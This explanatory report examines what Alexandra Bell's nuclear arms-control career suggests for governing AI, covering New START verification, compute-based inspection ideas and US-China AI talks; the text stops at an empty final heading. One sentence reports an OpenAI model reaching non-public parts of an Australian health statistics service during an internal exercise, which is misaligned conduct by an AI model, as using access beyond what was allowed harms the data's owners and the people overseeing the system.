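# Alexandra Bell on arms control lessons for governing AI and emerging technology

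## Bell's career and what she has said about AI

Alexandra Bell is an American arms control specialist and former diplomat. Since February 2025 she has been president and chief executive of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit newsroom that covers nuclear weapons, climate change, biological threats and new technologies that can disrupt security or society, above all AI. She previously worked in nuclear policy for well over a decade, much of it at the US State Department, and now also speaks publicly about AI.

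Nuclear rivals who distrusted each other still found ways to limit their weapons, or at least to disclose what they had built. People who worry about AI want to know which of those methods would work for AI. Bell has worked on nuclear arms control, but her statements on AI are few and mostly general. Many of the lessons for AI that one could draw from her work are therefore inferences from what she says about nuclear weapons that she has not made herself.

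Arms control means the limits, rules or exchanges of information that rivals agree on to reduce the danger from weapons, whether or not they write them into a treaty. Examples include a cap on warheads and an agreement to send the other side regular data about one's missiles. Risk reduction is narrower and aims to lower the chance of a war by mistake, through measures such as hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, without limiting the weapons. Bell uses "arms control" to cover both. On a panel in May 2026, she said that arms control "is never just treaties" and counted crisis communication, launch notification, military and scientific exchanges and norms among its tools, according to the podcast transcript of Network 20/20's *Rising Proliferation*. By that definition, two governments could practise arms control on AI without limiting any AI systems.

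### From New START to the Bulletin

Bell served as a Peace Corps volunteer in Jamaica from 2001 to 2003, according to the biography in Just Security's *Alexandra Bell*, and later worked on nuclear policy at the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, and the Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that supports work to reduce nuclear threats. She joined the State Department in 2010 and worked there on the ratification of New START, which required the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. The treaty, which the United States and Russia signed that year, limited both countries' long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026.

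From 2017 to 2021 Bell was senior policy director at an advocacy organisation, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and held the same post at another, the Council for a Livable World. She returned to government in 2021 as deputy assistant secretary of state for nuclear affairs. In that post she managed two offices, one for strategic stability and deterrence and one for multilateral nuclear affairs, according to the biography accompanying Drupal's *The Security Implications of AI* (2026), the announcement of a talk she gave. In the last two years of the Biden administration she also led the US delegation to the P5 Process, the talks on nuclear matters among the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. None of these posts was specifically about AI, but in Geneva in July 2024 she spoke for the government about human control, the commitment that only a person decides whether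 to use nuclear weapons.

### The Doomsday Clock

In 1945, Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists who had worked on the first atomic weapons founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the organisation that Bell took over. Two years later it created the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for catastrophe. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) explains that the organisation's Science and Security Board sets the Clock each year in consultation with a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. Bell oversees the Clock's management and speaks at its unveiling, but the Science and Security Board decides the time.

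On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Doomsday Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. Its reasons included AI, the coming expiry of New START, record climate trends and biological threats. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' press release, *Doomsday Clock Moves Closer to Midnight as Global Existential Threats Worsen* (2026), the board asked for international guidelines on the use of AI. Readers may mistake this request for Bell's because her quotation follows it directly.

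The Clock is good evidence that Bell's organisation places AI among the gravest dangers, but poor evidence of how large that danger is. A sceptical essay, AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, compares the 85 seconds with the 12 minutes at which the Clock stood after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The comparison looks absurd if both settings are read as measurements of the same danger, but the 1960s setting reflected the danger of nuclear war, while today's also reflects climate change, pandemics and AI. The board also publishes one time for all the threats together, so there is no way to tell how many of the four seconds are due to AI.

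### Her statements on AI, in order

Bell brought up AI in her first days on the job, when Katrina Miller of the New York Times interviewed her in February 2025. Portside's *It’s 89 Seconds Until Doomsday and Her First Day on the Job* reprints the conversation in full. Asked how the present nuclear danger differs from earlier ones, Bell said that the Cold War was a contest between two powers and that the present situation is more complex. She said nuclear experts will not find the solutions alone and have to talk with experts in AI, quantum technology, biotechnology and climate change.

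Bell went slightly further in *Raising Awareness and Building Community is Key to Reducing Nuclear Threat*, an undated interview from the same year with her former employer, Ploughshares. She described the arrival of AI as a change in the security environment and said it could be used "both for good and bad", almost the same phrase she had used earlier in the interview for the dawn of the nuclear age. She also said that governments began to build controls on nuclear weapons only after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to catastrophe, and that the trick is to get people talking "before a crisis happens". Bell does not connect these remarks into an argument about AI, but together they suggest that it would be better to act on AI before a crisis than to wait for one, as the nuclear powers did.

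In July 2025, *Nature* ran a feature on avoiding nuclear war in an age of AI, which Globeistan reposted as *How to avoid nuclear war in an era of AI and misinformation*. The journalist, rather than Bell, warns that AI could bring uncertainty into military decisions. Bell is quoted as saying that the world has come to "a reckoning point" in reference to the nuclear age.

The Bulletin paid more attention to AI that autumn. In October it announced a year-long series, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI Power Trip* (2025), on the power that AI developers are gaining over government, energy and the military. The series was announced with money from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. At the Bulletin's annual event on 12 November, Bell and the editor in chief, John Mecklin, spoke with two AI experts, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Jaan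 Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute. The newsletter announcing a video recording of the event names the speakers but doesn't report what they said (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

Two essays followed in December. Bell wrote "Eighty years and 89 seconds" for the eightieth-anniversary issue, and its one-line summary says that every nuclear challenge is trending in the wrong direction. The contents of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *December 2025* (2025) list it in the nuclear section, with separate articles on catastrophic AI risk, AI governance and managing nuclear crises in an AI world. The other essay criticised the Trump administration's National Security Strategy for almost entirely ignoring existential risks (threats to humanity's survival). The newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) quotes her warning that a world of purely self-interested states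 is the quickest route to midnight. That argument would apply to AI as much as to nuclear weapons, but the quoted passage does not mention AI.

At the Clock announcement in January 2026, Bell listed disruptive technologies with nuclear weapons and climate change as growing risks. "Catastrophic risks are on the rise, cooperation is on the decline", she said, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* (2026). In February the Bulletin listed her among the speakers at an online discussion of AI in nuclear command and control, the people, sensors, computers and communications through which a state detects an attack and orders a nuclear response. The announcement, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Decision Time* (2026), gives the questions for debate but not her answers. So does Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Expertise on Demand* (2026),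 for an April event on AI and human expertise.

Bell discussed AI most fully between those two events, on 25 March 2026, in a keynote at DrupalCon Chicago, a conference for people who build websites with the free software Drupal. According to Drupal's abstract for the talk, AI could "bring hope or wreak havoc" in fields from nuclear proliferation to public health, governments and civil society need to weigh its costs against its benefits, and Bell would explain how to manage the threats. A week later Acquia, a company whose business depends on Drupal, summarised the talk in a blog post, *When the Clock Ticks Closer* (2026). According to that post, Bell told the story of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who distrusted a false missile alarm in 1983. She also described the electricity and water that data centres draw from communities already short of both, and the mining and electronic waste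 behind AI hardware. She closed by urging her listeners to prepare and to demand accountability from leaders and industry.

The blog post is a weaker source than a transcript because it doesn't quote Bell directly and mixes her points with the company's. For instance, the passage recommending AI as an amplifier of human expertise is Acquia's view of web development. The post reports an appeal to the public about managing the threats, but no policy.

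The May 2026 panel is better documented, but Bell mentioned AI in only one sentence. In an opening survey of the nuclear order, she said that AI and other disruptive technologies "threaten to upend how we've understood strategic stability", the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. The moderator put the questions about AI to another panellist, Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security. Pettyjohn explained that AI could combine data from satellites and aircraft to locate mobile missile launchers, which would make a first strike against them more tempting. She added that armed forces also want AI so they can act faster than their enemies, which leaves people less time to notice a mistake.

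That panel appears to be Bell's latest public statement on AI. Other people at the Bulletin wrote or spoke about the subject in the second half of 2026. In July, Diaz-Maurin (2026) reported in *AI for peace* on a meeting at the Vatican where Nobel laureates and religious leaders warned that combining AI with nuclear weapons is eroding human control. In September, Daniel Holz, a University of Chicago physicist who helped set the 2026 Clock, called AI an extremely urgent threat and likened its power to that of the atom, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *距“灭绝”仅85秒！末日时钟专家警告：AI就是这个时代的原子弹* (2026). Bell has used that comparison more sparingly.

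### Her general position

The claim about AI that Bell repeats most closely is that technologies are advancing faster than our ability to understand them, "much less control them". The wording is nearly the same in the keynote abstract and in her remarks on the panel two months later. She does not say how far understanding or control lags behind. Putting understanding before control makes sense coming from an arms controller, because negotiators cannot limit a thing until they can define and count it.

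This claim is hard to reconcile with another of hers. She told Network 20/20 that New START was the product of "50 years of work", of lessons learned and procedures repeated. If AI changes from month to month, a method that takes half a century will be too slow. Bell has not addressed this difficulty for AI, but her remarks on nuclear weapons offer a partial reply. She says that modest tools such as notifications and exchanges "buy time to change behavior" while nothing larger is achievable. It is unclear whether they would provide enough time for AI.

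She also holds that the great risks are linked. She argues that climate change may drive mass migration, that migration raises tension between states, and that nuclear war becomes more likely if more of those states have nuclear weapons. On AI, she told Ploughshares only that emerging and disruptive technologies "affect everything", which is too vague to guide policy. This is where she most needs help from specialists like Pettyjohn, and she would probably agree, since she asked for exactly that kind of exchange in her first interview.

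Bell said in both February 2025 and May 2026 that new approaches should be "informed by the past, but not shackled to it". On the panel, she explained that governments should start from what would improve their security and then look for mechanisms that deliver it. She said they should expect slow work and accept partial gains, since no grand bargain will settle everything at once. Her advice is general enough to apply to AI, but she was answering a question about nuclear arms control, so applying it to AI is an inference.

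Bell told Ploughshares that she personally believes nuclear risk "is the most dangerous" of these dangers because of the speed and scope of the devastation, but that nobody should ignore the others. She told the New York Times that an intercontinental missile needs about 33 minutes to reach its target, and that if governments get the nuclear problem wrong, "nothing else matters". Many people who work on AI risk would put AI first. Bell has not estimated the chance that AI itself causes a catastrophe, nor has she argued that AI is safe.

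AI is a small part of Bell's public record. She gave one keynote entirely about it and took part in three Bulletin events that were about AI or included AI experts. Elsewhere, she mentions it in a sentence or two when discussing nuclear weapons. She does not propose a design for an AI treaty in any of these statements. She has not said which systems or activities a treaty should limit, which states or companies should join, or how each party should verify that the others are complying.

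## Checking compliance: New START and what an AI agreement could borrow

Much of New START, the treaty whose ratification Bell worked on, deals with verification, which is how each party checks that the others are keeping an agreement. The treaty combined several checks, none sufficient alone, so a government that lied in one place would have had to repeat the lie in several others.

### How New START worked

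New START entered into force in February 2011 and gave both countries seven years to meet three limits. According to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), each could keep 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, 1,550 warheads on them, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, deployed or not. The last limit kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

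Negotiators also had to settle what counts as one warhead. On a missile, they counted each re-entry vehicle, the casing that protects a single warhead on its way back through the atmosphere. A bomber can carry 16 to 20 warheads, but they counted it as one because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage, so an inspector would find none on the aircraft. The treaty didn't limit stored warheads. Its limits therefore covered what the two countries could check and left out some of what makes an arsenal dangerous.

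Checking began with declarations that each country sent the other twice a year, giving its totals, including the number of warheads at each missile and submarine base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, in effect a serial number. Between declarations, each side notified the other when weapons moved or changed status. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left the factory at Votkinsk and report its arrival, which made the missile easier for US satellites to follow.

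Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts first declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its warheads. The hosts could cover the re-entry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year this way, but a government planning a false declaration could not know in advance which missiles they would choose.

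The treaty also banned each country from interfering with the other's satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, or using concealment to evade them. The State Department found that the declarations, notifications and inspections provided information about Russian forces that satellites could not provide on their own. The two countries also exchanged flight data from up to five missile tests a year, and a joint commission met at least twice a year to deal with problems.

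A simple calculation illustrates how well random checks can detect false declarations, though it is not the treaty's procedure. Suppose that 5% of a country's declared items are false and that inspectors make ten independent random checks. Each check has a 95% chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. For a 90% chance, inspectors would need 45 checks, or 230 if only 1% of the items were false.

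A 40% risk of exposure might deter a government with much to lose, especially since the risk grows each year, reaching 64% after a second year of ten checks. Small-scale cheating is much harder to catch. That may be one reason why verification, as Bell told Ploughshares, "has to be more complex, more intrusive" when the number of nuclear weapons is lower, though she did not explain why. Fifteen hidden warheads would matter far more if each side had 50 than if each had 1,550, so inspectors would have to look in places they could previously ignore.

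By 1 February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to official totals quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. Bell told Network 20/20 that there had been "something like 20,000" notifications, about a fifth too low. The Arms Control Association reported that the count had passed 14,700 by February 2018, so her figure would have been about right in 2020. Each country was allowed 18 inspections a year, for a combined 324 in the nine years before the pandemic, so they used practically all of them.

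### The end of the treaty

The checks stopped well before the treaty expired. In March 2020 both governments agreed to pause inspections because of COVID-19. When the United States asked to resume them in August 2022, Russia exempted all its sites from inspection, saying that US travel and visa restrictions kept Russian inspectors from inspecting US sites. The US government denied this. On 21 February 2023 President Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation, and a week later Russia stopped sending data and notifications.

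The United States then withheld its own data and, from June, its notifications under the treaty. It kept announcing missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it to (State Department, 2023). Russia promised to continue its launch notices too, so a modest risk-reduction measure outlasted the far more elaborate system built on it.

Russia also promised to stay within the limits, but the United States could no longer confirm that it did. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia had reported 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum. The State Department was highly confident that Russia made no large breach in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Without inspections, US intelligence could still rule out a large violation but not a small one. The department added that inspections would not have removed all the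 uncertainty.

In September 2025 Russia proposed that both sides observe New START's central limits for another year after the treaty ended. The United States did not respond, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Axios reported that day that the two governments were drafting an informal extension, according to the notes to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's podcast with Bell, *With Doomsday Approaching, Is It Time for a New Start?* (2026). No binding limits have replaced the treaty. In September 2026 President Trump called for three-way negotiations with Russia and China, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Trump calls for trilateral U.S.-Russia-China negotiations after Xi visit* (2026). He met both countries' leaders in Shenzhen in November. Averre (2026) had predicted in *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* that he would be disappointed there if he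 wanted a grand bargain. The three countries are now to discuss nuclear risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), published in December, but risk reduction alone would not restore a cap on warheads.

Bell told Network 20/20 that the lost treaties had created transparency and predictability and had given the United States intelligence it "couldn't get any other way". The State Department's trouble with Russia's warhead count supports her claim about intelligence. She expects that without the treaties, governments will assume the worst about each other and military planners will prepare for an unlimited competition. The United States never had such a treaty with China, and Bell says it does not know the exact number of warheads there or how ready they are for launch, although commercial satellite pictures show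 hundreds of new missile silos in western China.

### What inspectors could count in AI

Bell has not applied any of this to AI. The people who have done so mostly start with compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI models. Two of them, Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress and Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, explained their approach in a 2026 Center for Humane Technology podcast, *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*. Egan argues that anyone can copy data, algorithms and finished models, whereas chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Fist estimates that Nvidia designs about 90% of the world's AI chips and that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of those.

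An AI agreement could therefore begin with a list, as New START did. The list would record how many chips each data centre holds and their identifiers. Governments could require a notification when chips leave the factory, much as Russia gave notice of missiles leaving Votkinsk. The limit is harder to set because the same chip can help to design a drug or a pathogen, whereas a warhead is dangerous wherever it is. An agreement would probably have to limit what people do with the chips. The podcast's host, Tristan Harris, gave the example of a rule that lets everyone run existing models but forbids training more powerful ones.

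Egan wants engineers to develop verification tools now, before governments agree on what to limit. That reverses Bell's advice on nuclear weapons, which is to decide on the goal before the mechanism. One practical reason to start early is that hardware is slow to change. Fist says chip designers must fix a design about a year before production, and the new chips would need at least another year to make up most of the world's compute. But if engineers start before governments agree on a goal, they risk spending those two years on tools that measure the wrong thing.

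Some of the tools already exist. An inspector can check where a chip is by sending it a signal over the internet and timing the reply, which is not possible with a warhead. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. A cheat can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther off, but cannot make it seem nearer without faking the chip's identity.

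Inspectors could also visit in person. Fist said that there are about 20 million AI chips in the world and that, according to his group's modelling, it would take around 10,000 inspections a year to be 90% confident that they are all where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) makes about 3,000 inspections of civilian nuclear sites a year. Fist did not describe the model, and no random sample can show that every chip is in place. If each inspection checked one chip picked at random, 10,000 inspections would have a 90% chance of exposing a diversion of about 4,600 chips, by the formula used above for false declarations. A smaller diversion would be more likely to go unnoticed. That may be tolerable if dangerous training runs need many more than 4,600 chips, but it would be a serious gap if they need fewer.

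An inspector can know where a chip is without knowing what it is doing. Egan described early research that uses electricity use and activity levels to determine whether a group of chips is training a model or only running one, without looking at the data inside. This method does not show which model is being trained. Many chips also have a sealed area that can record what program ran there and sign the record with a secret key. For now, this helps operators who want to prove that they ran a permitted program, but it does not prove that nothing else ran on other chips.

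Undeclared chips are a problem for all of these methods. Egan said that large data centres are easy to find from space at present, but states could start to build underground, and many chips already in use are hard to trace. Nuclear inspectors had a similar problem. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA inspected only the sites Iraq declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Governments later gave it wider powers to investigate undeclared sites. Egan takes this as a reason to start with an imperfect system and improve it, but it's also a warning, because the improvement came only after the inspectors had failed.

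Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that a state could update its software after inspectors leave, which takes far less time than building another missile. They suggest continuous monitoring, or building the permitted functions into the hardware so that no update can change them. Egan thinks tamper-proof monitoring is well over a year away. Fist calls a system based on today's chips workable but "extremely brittle", and he believes that fewer than 50 people are working on the engineering.

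Controlling compute also works much better before a model exists than afterwards. Training a leading model takes far more chips than running it, and a stolen or published model can spread without new training. Training also needs less compute over time. Lamberth and Scharre cite a finding that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that needs 16,000 chips today would need 1,000 in three years. New START's limit of 1,550 warheads could stay the same throughout the treaty, but an AI agreement would have to keep lowering its threshold, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips. Bell's point about lower numbers and more intrusive checks would then also apply to AI, although she has not said so.

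### Whether it could work

The most direct attack on the whole idea comes from Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and that treating it as a class of weapons to count and cap is a category error. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of the part of the article that makes this argument, from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of them.)

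They are right about finished models, and counting chips does not answer that objection. But arms controllers have often limited something visible in place of the thing they feared. Lamberth and Scharre note that several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because a ban on only the nuclear-armed ones would have been harder to verify. An AI agreement could similarly limit large training runs. Such a rule would also restrict harmless projects, and AI has many more civilian uses than long-range missiles do.

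Dodge and Hochberg also expect China to cheat. They argue that US law would hold American companies to an agreement while the Chinese government ignored it, and that China would gain from any slowdown because it is behind in models and chips. New START partly supports their view. The United States noticed at once when Russia refused inspections but could not make it resume them. It could, however, withhold its own data in return. Lamberth and Scharre consider such reciprocity the main reason states keep agreements, and cite a study of 48 interstate wars in which one side's violations almost always led to violations by the other. An AI agreement would therefore have to leave each side able to respond quickly to a breach. Detection would come too late to help if a few months of secret training gave the cheating side a lasting lead.

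Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and access to cloud computing instead of seeking an agreement. Yet they admit that chips get past the current controls, and mention three men charged in Singapore over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Enforcing export controls requires knowing where the chips are, which is also the first thing an AI treaty would have to establish. Fist proposes that the United States permit more exports of chips that can report their location. Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain will last five to ten years. If so, their policy would only delay China, and the United States would have more to offer in a negotiation now than after it loses its advantage.

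Inspection also puts secrets at risk. Lamberth and Scharre quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who say that a state needs enough transparency to be sure its rival is complying, but that the same transparency can reveal weaknesses to exploit in an arms race or a war. Nuclear negotiators avoided this problem by showing inspectors one fact and hiding the rest. The covers on re-entry vehicles did this under New START. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, an American X-ray scanner at Soviet missile factories measured only the diameter of each missile that left by rail.

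Fist suggests a digital version. An operator keeps a private log of how it uses its chips and publishes a fingerprint of the log, a short code computed from its contents. Changing the log later would change the fingerprint, so inspectors could detect it. The method protects secrets well, but it can't show whether the log was accurate to begin with. To prevent false entries, the chip itself would have to write the log, which brings back the problem of tampering. Inspections are also riskier than they are with missiles, because an inspector who gets into the wrong computer might copy an entire model, while measuring a missile's width doesn't give an inspector the missile.

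Even people who favour arms control for AI concede that it doesn't fit the usual form of a treaty. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) accept that AI's most important effects may not come from objects that anyone can count or ban. They propose "anticipatory arms control", meaning restraint before a technology takes on a military form or becomes hard to restrict, for instance when a laboratory decides whether and how to release a model. They see no point in waiting for existing institutions. At the 2026 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, negotiators removed all language on AI from the draft text, and the conference still failed to agree on a final document.

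In April 2026 their institute, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought more than 100 people from governments, universities and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers later published seven principles, including that AI developers must help anticipate risks and that decisions to use nuclear weapons must remain under meaningful human control. There is some historical reason to act early. Lamberth and Scharre observe that states have banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space, and suggest that governments may give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it.

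This approach fits Bell's advice to get people talking before a crisis, and it avoids the problem of how to count software, largely by putting off verification. The seven principles include no procedure for checking whether a laboratory or government follows them, and the one on human control would be especially hard to check from outside. Shaw and colleagues think AI could eventually help with verification, for example by spotting changes at sensitive sites in satellite images. For now, they offer developers, governments and weapons experts a place to meet, and a second conference is planned for April 2027.

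## Talking to Russia and China before there is a deal

Bell thinks rivals gain from meeting regularly even when they agree on nothing. When the moderator of the May 2026 panel asked for closing wishes, she told Network 20/20 that she wanted the five countries of the P5 Process to hold a sustained conversation about their nuclear forces and doctrines, and the United States to hold separate talks with Russia and with China. She said they need not think there is "a deal right around the corner", because "the process itself is valuable".

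### Why she values the meetings

Bell's model is the long contact between Washington and Moscow. *A New Nuclear Age* (Roberts, 2026), an article from a foundation that funds the Bulletin, quotes her describing it as "a constant churn of meetings, of scientific exchanges, of dialogues". Some of these were very frustrating and seemed pointless, but the two governments kept meeting even when relations were at their worst. They have since stopped, and Bell said on the panel that they are therefore losing the "muscle memory" of negotiating, including a rapport with the person across the table.

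The history of New START shows what she means by 50 years of work. Kissinger and Allison (2023) recount in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that the United States and the Soviet Union began with modest steps, such as an informal understanding not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Treaties signed in 1972 and 1979 limited the growth in missile launchers, and those signed in 1991 and 2010 reduced their number. New START's ban on interfering with satellites thus began as an unwritten arrangement between two governments still racing for superiority.

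It is harder to show that the meetings caused the agreements. Kissinger and Allison put more weight on fear, arguing that the superpowers limited themselves once each knew it would be destroyed in return if it attacked. On that reading, the diplomats kept meeting because their governments already had a reason to agree. Both explanations can be true, but the difference matters for AI because neither the United States nor China has yet concluded that racing ahead would lead to its own destruction.

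Bell is impatient with people who declare arms control dead. "It's not a living entity, it's a set of tools", she said, and governments choose whether to use them. When a treaty expires, governments still have other tools, such as hotlines and norms. She therefore advises patience and accepting partial gains. A government that counts only treaties will see ten years without one as a failure, even if a hotline prevented a war.

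### The small-steps proposal and the P5 Process

Bell had already turned this view into a list of measures in *To Reboot Arms Control, Start with Small Steps*, an October 2020 Defense One article she wrote with the Russian analyst Andrey Baklitskiy and the Chinese analyst Tong Zhao. At the time, governments disagreed about who should take part in talks. The United States wanted three-way talks with Russia and China, China wanted Britain and France included too, and Russia thought only two-way talks were realistic for the time being. The article proposed choosing the participants according to the subject. The United States and Russia could negotiate over long-range nuclear weapons, China could join them on missile defence and space, and a wider group could discuss new technologies because more countries have a stake in them. The article does not mention AI, but AI would fit that last category.

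The three also asked governments to recruit and train negotiators, since Russia and the United States had held no formal talks for a decade. They wanted all five recognised nuclear powers to reaffirm the moratorium on nuclear tests and to have the hotlines and launch notices that only some of them shared. They suggested starting on the hotlines and notices in the P5 Process, the existing dialogue among the five. Germany could bring experts from the rival capitals together.

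Bell later led the US delegation to that forum. Its members are the five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, which excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In February 2025 it was the only forum where the United States, China and Russia discussed nuclear risk reduction, according to the interview that Portside reprints. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, gives the fullest account of its work in Bell's time in Kimball and Giacomo (2024), *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. Stewart said that experts from the five countries were meeting under Russian chairmanship, and that the Americans were answering questions about their nuclear policies, asking the others about theirs and pressing for "more substantive results".

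The forum was still meeting a year after Russia suspended New START, which supports Bell's belief in talks that do not depend on a treaty. But Stewart could not name any measure the five had agreed on. In 2026, Bell wanted talks "at a far deeper scale than we've been doing in the past", which suggests that she found the earlier talks she took part in too shallow.

### China and the missile silos

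Bell's clearest example of what talking can and cannot do is her exchanges with Chinese officials, some of whom denied to her face that China was expanding its nuclear forces. She told the panel that China had at first explained the new silos in its western desert as windmills, and that her response was that Americans know what windmills look like from space. She also pointed to growing missile factories, new plants for fissile material (the uranium or plutonium in a warhead) and activity at China's nuclear test site. All of this was visible in commercial satellite pictures, so she could cite it without revealing US intelligence. She said she told the officials, "If you're not building up, please explain to me what you're doing", and added that a false American assumption would be a problem for China too.

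Bell does not mention getting an explanation. Chinese officials did learn from the exchange how Washington interpreted the silos, which could matter in a crisis. Bell thinks Beijing is bad at judging how Washington will react. When a Chinese spy balloon crossed the United States during the Biden administration, her counterparts seemed surprised at the anger it caused, since everyone spies on everyone. She told them to imagine a reaction many times stronger if the two countries ever fought.

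Beijing argues against three-way limits on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. "And that is true", Bell said. The US Defense Department estimates that China has around 600 weapons and may have more than 1,000 by 2030. A common ceiling at New START's 1,550 deployed warheads would let China more than double its arsenal, while a freeze would keep it permanently behind, so neither option would appeal to all three countries.

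Bell would put off the question of limits. She wants a sustained conversation in which the United States listens before it decides on first steps, and she would let China raise American conventional forces in the region. The 2020 article had gone further and suggested agreements that cover both nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. China has more land-based conventional missiles than the United States or Russia, so each side would have something to trade.

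Stewart's experience shows how slow such talks can be. She met her Chinese counterpart in November 2023, in the first such consultations for several years. The Americans asked how China's build-up fitted its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and the Chinese could not answer many of their questions. The United States also offered to exchange launch notices, as China already does with Russia, but China had not accepted by the following April. Stewart said the two governments disagree about basic concepts and Washington sees openness as stabilising. A country with a small arsenal has reason to doubt that, because an enemy who knows where all its missiles are can try to destroy them. Beijing is now willing to discuss nuclear risk reduction with Washington and Moscow together, but it has not accepted limits.

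### The US–China talks on AI

The two governments' talks about AI are much newer. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to start them in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks and global governance, according to a research centre at Fudan University. That November the presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* noted that little further cooperation had followed by May 2026, when President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch a new dialogue.

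The next official talks on AI took place in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. They were the first under the Trump administration, as the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) had reported they would be. The Chinese commerce ministry said officials held them as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents but kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

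A few days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a regular AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) announced another exchange for November and said that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. As Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House published the same AI agreement as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" but did not make clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

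An incident channel is risk reduction in the sense Bell uses for nuclear weapons, though applying her ideas to it is an inference. Launch notices work because both sides know what a missile launch is, but there is no such definition for AI incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Christopher LaRoche, writing in Bell's Bulletin, argued that without shared criteria for an alert and the response to it, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The article also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise. The two governments have published nothing that settles whether an American company's accident in a third country would call for a message to Beijing.

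That is a good reason to talk before drafting a treaty. Stewart made a similar point in 2024 when she said that governments had no agreed definition of AI, and that a binding text could be out of date within a week. Bessent wants the dialogue to cover safety checks before a model's release and human authority over important decisions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. His proposal resembles the scientific exchanges on Bell's list.

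Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two had agreed on minimum safeguards, but the Chinese account of the meeting mentions no such agreement. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke out in Shenzhen against global rules that might constrain AI. Two days before the meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for November's exchange, and there appear to be no public reports that the exchange took place.

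### Unequal positions

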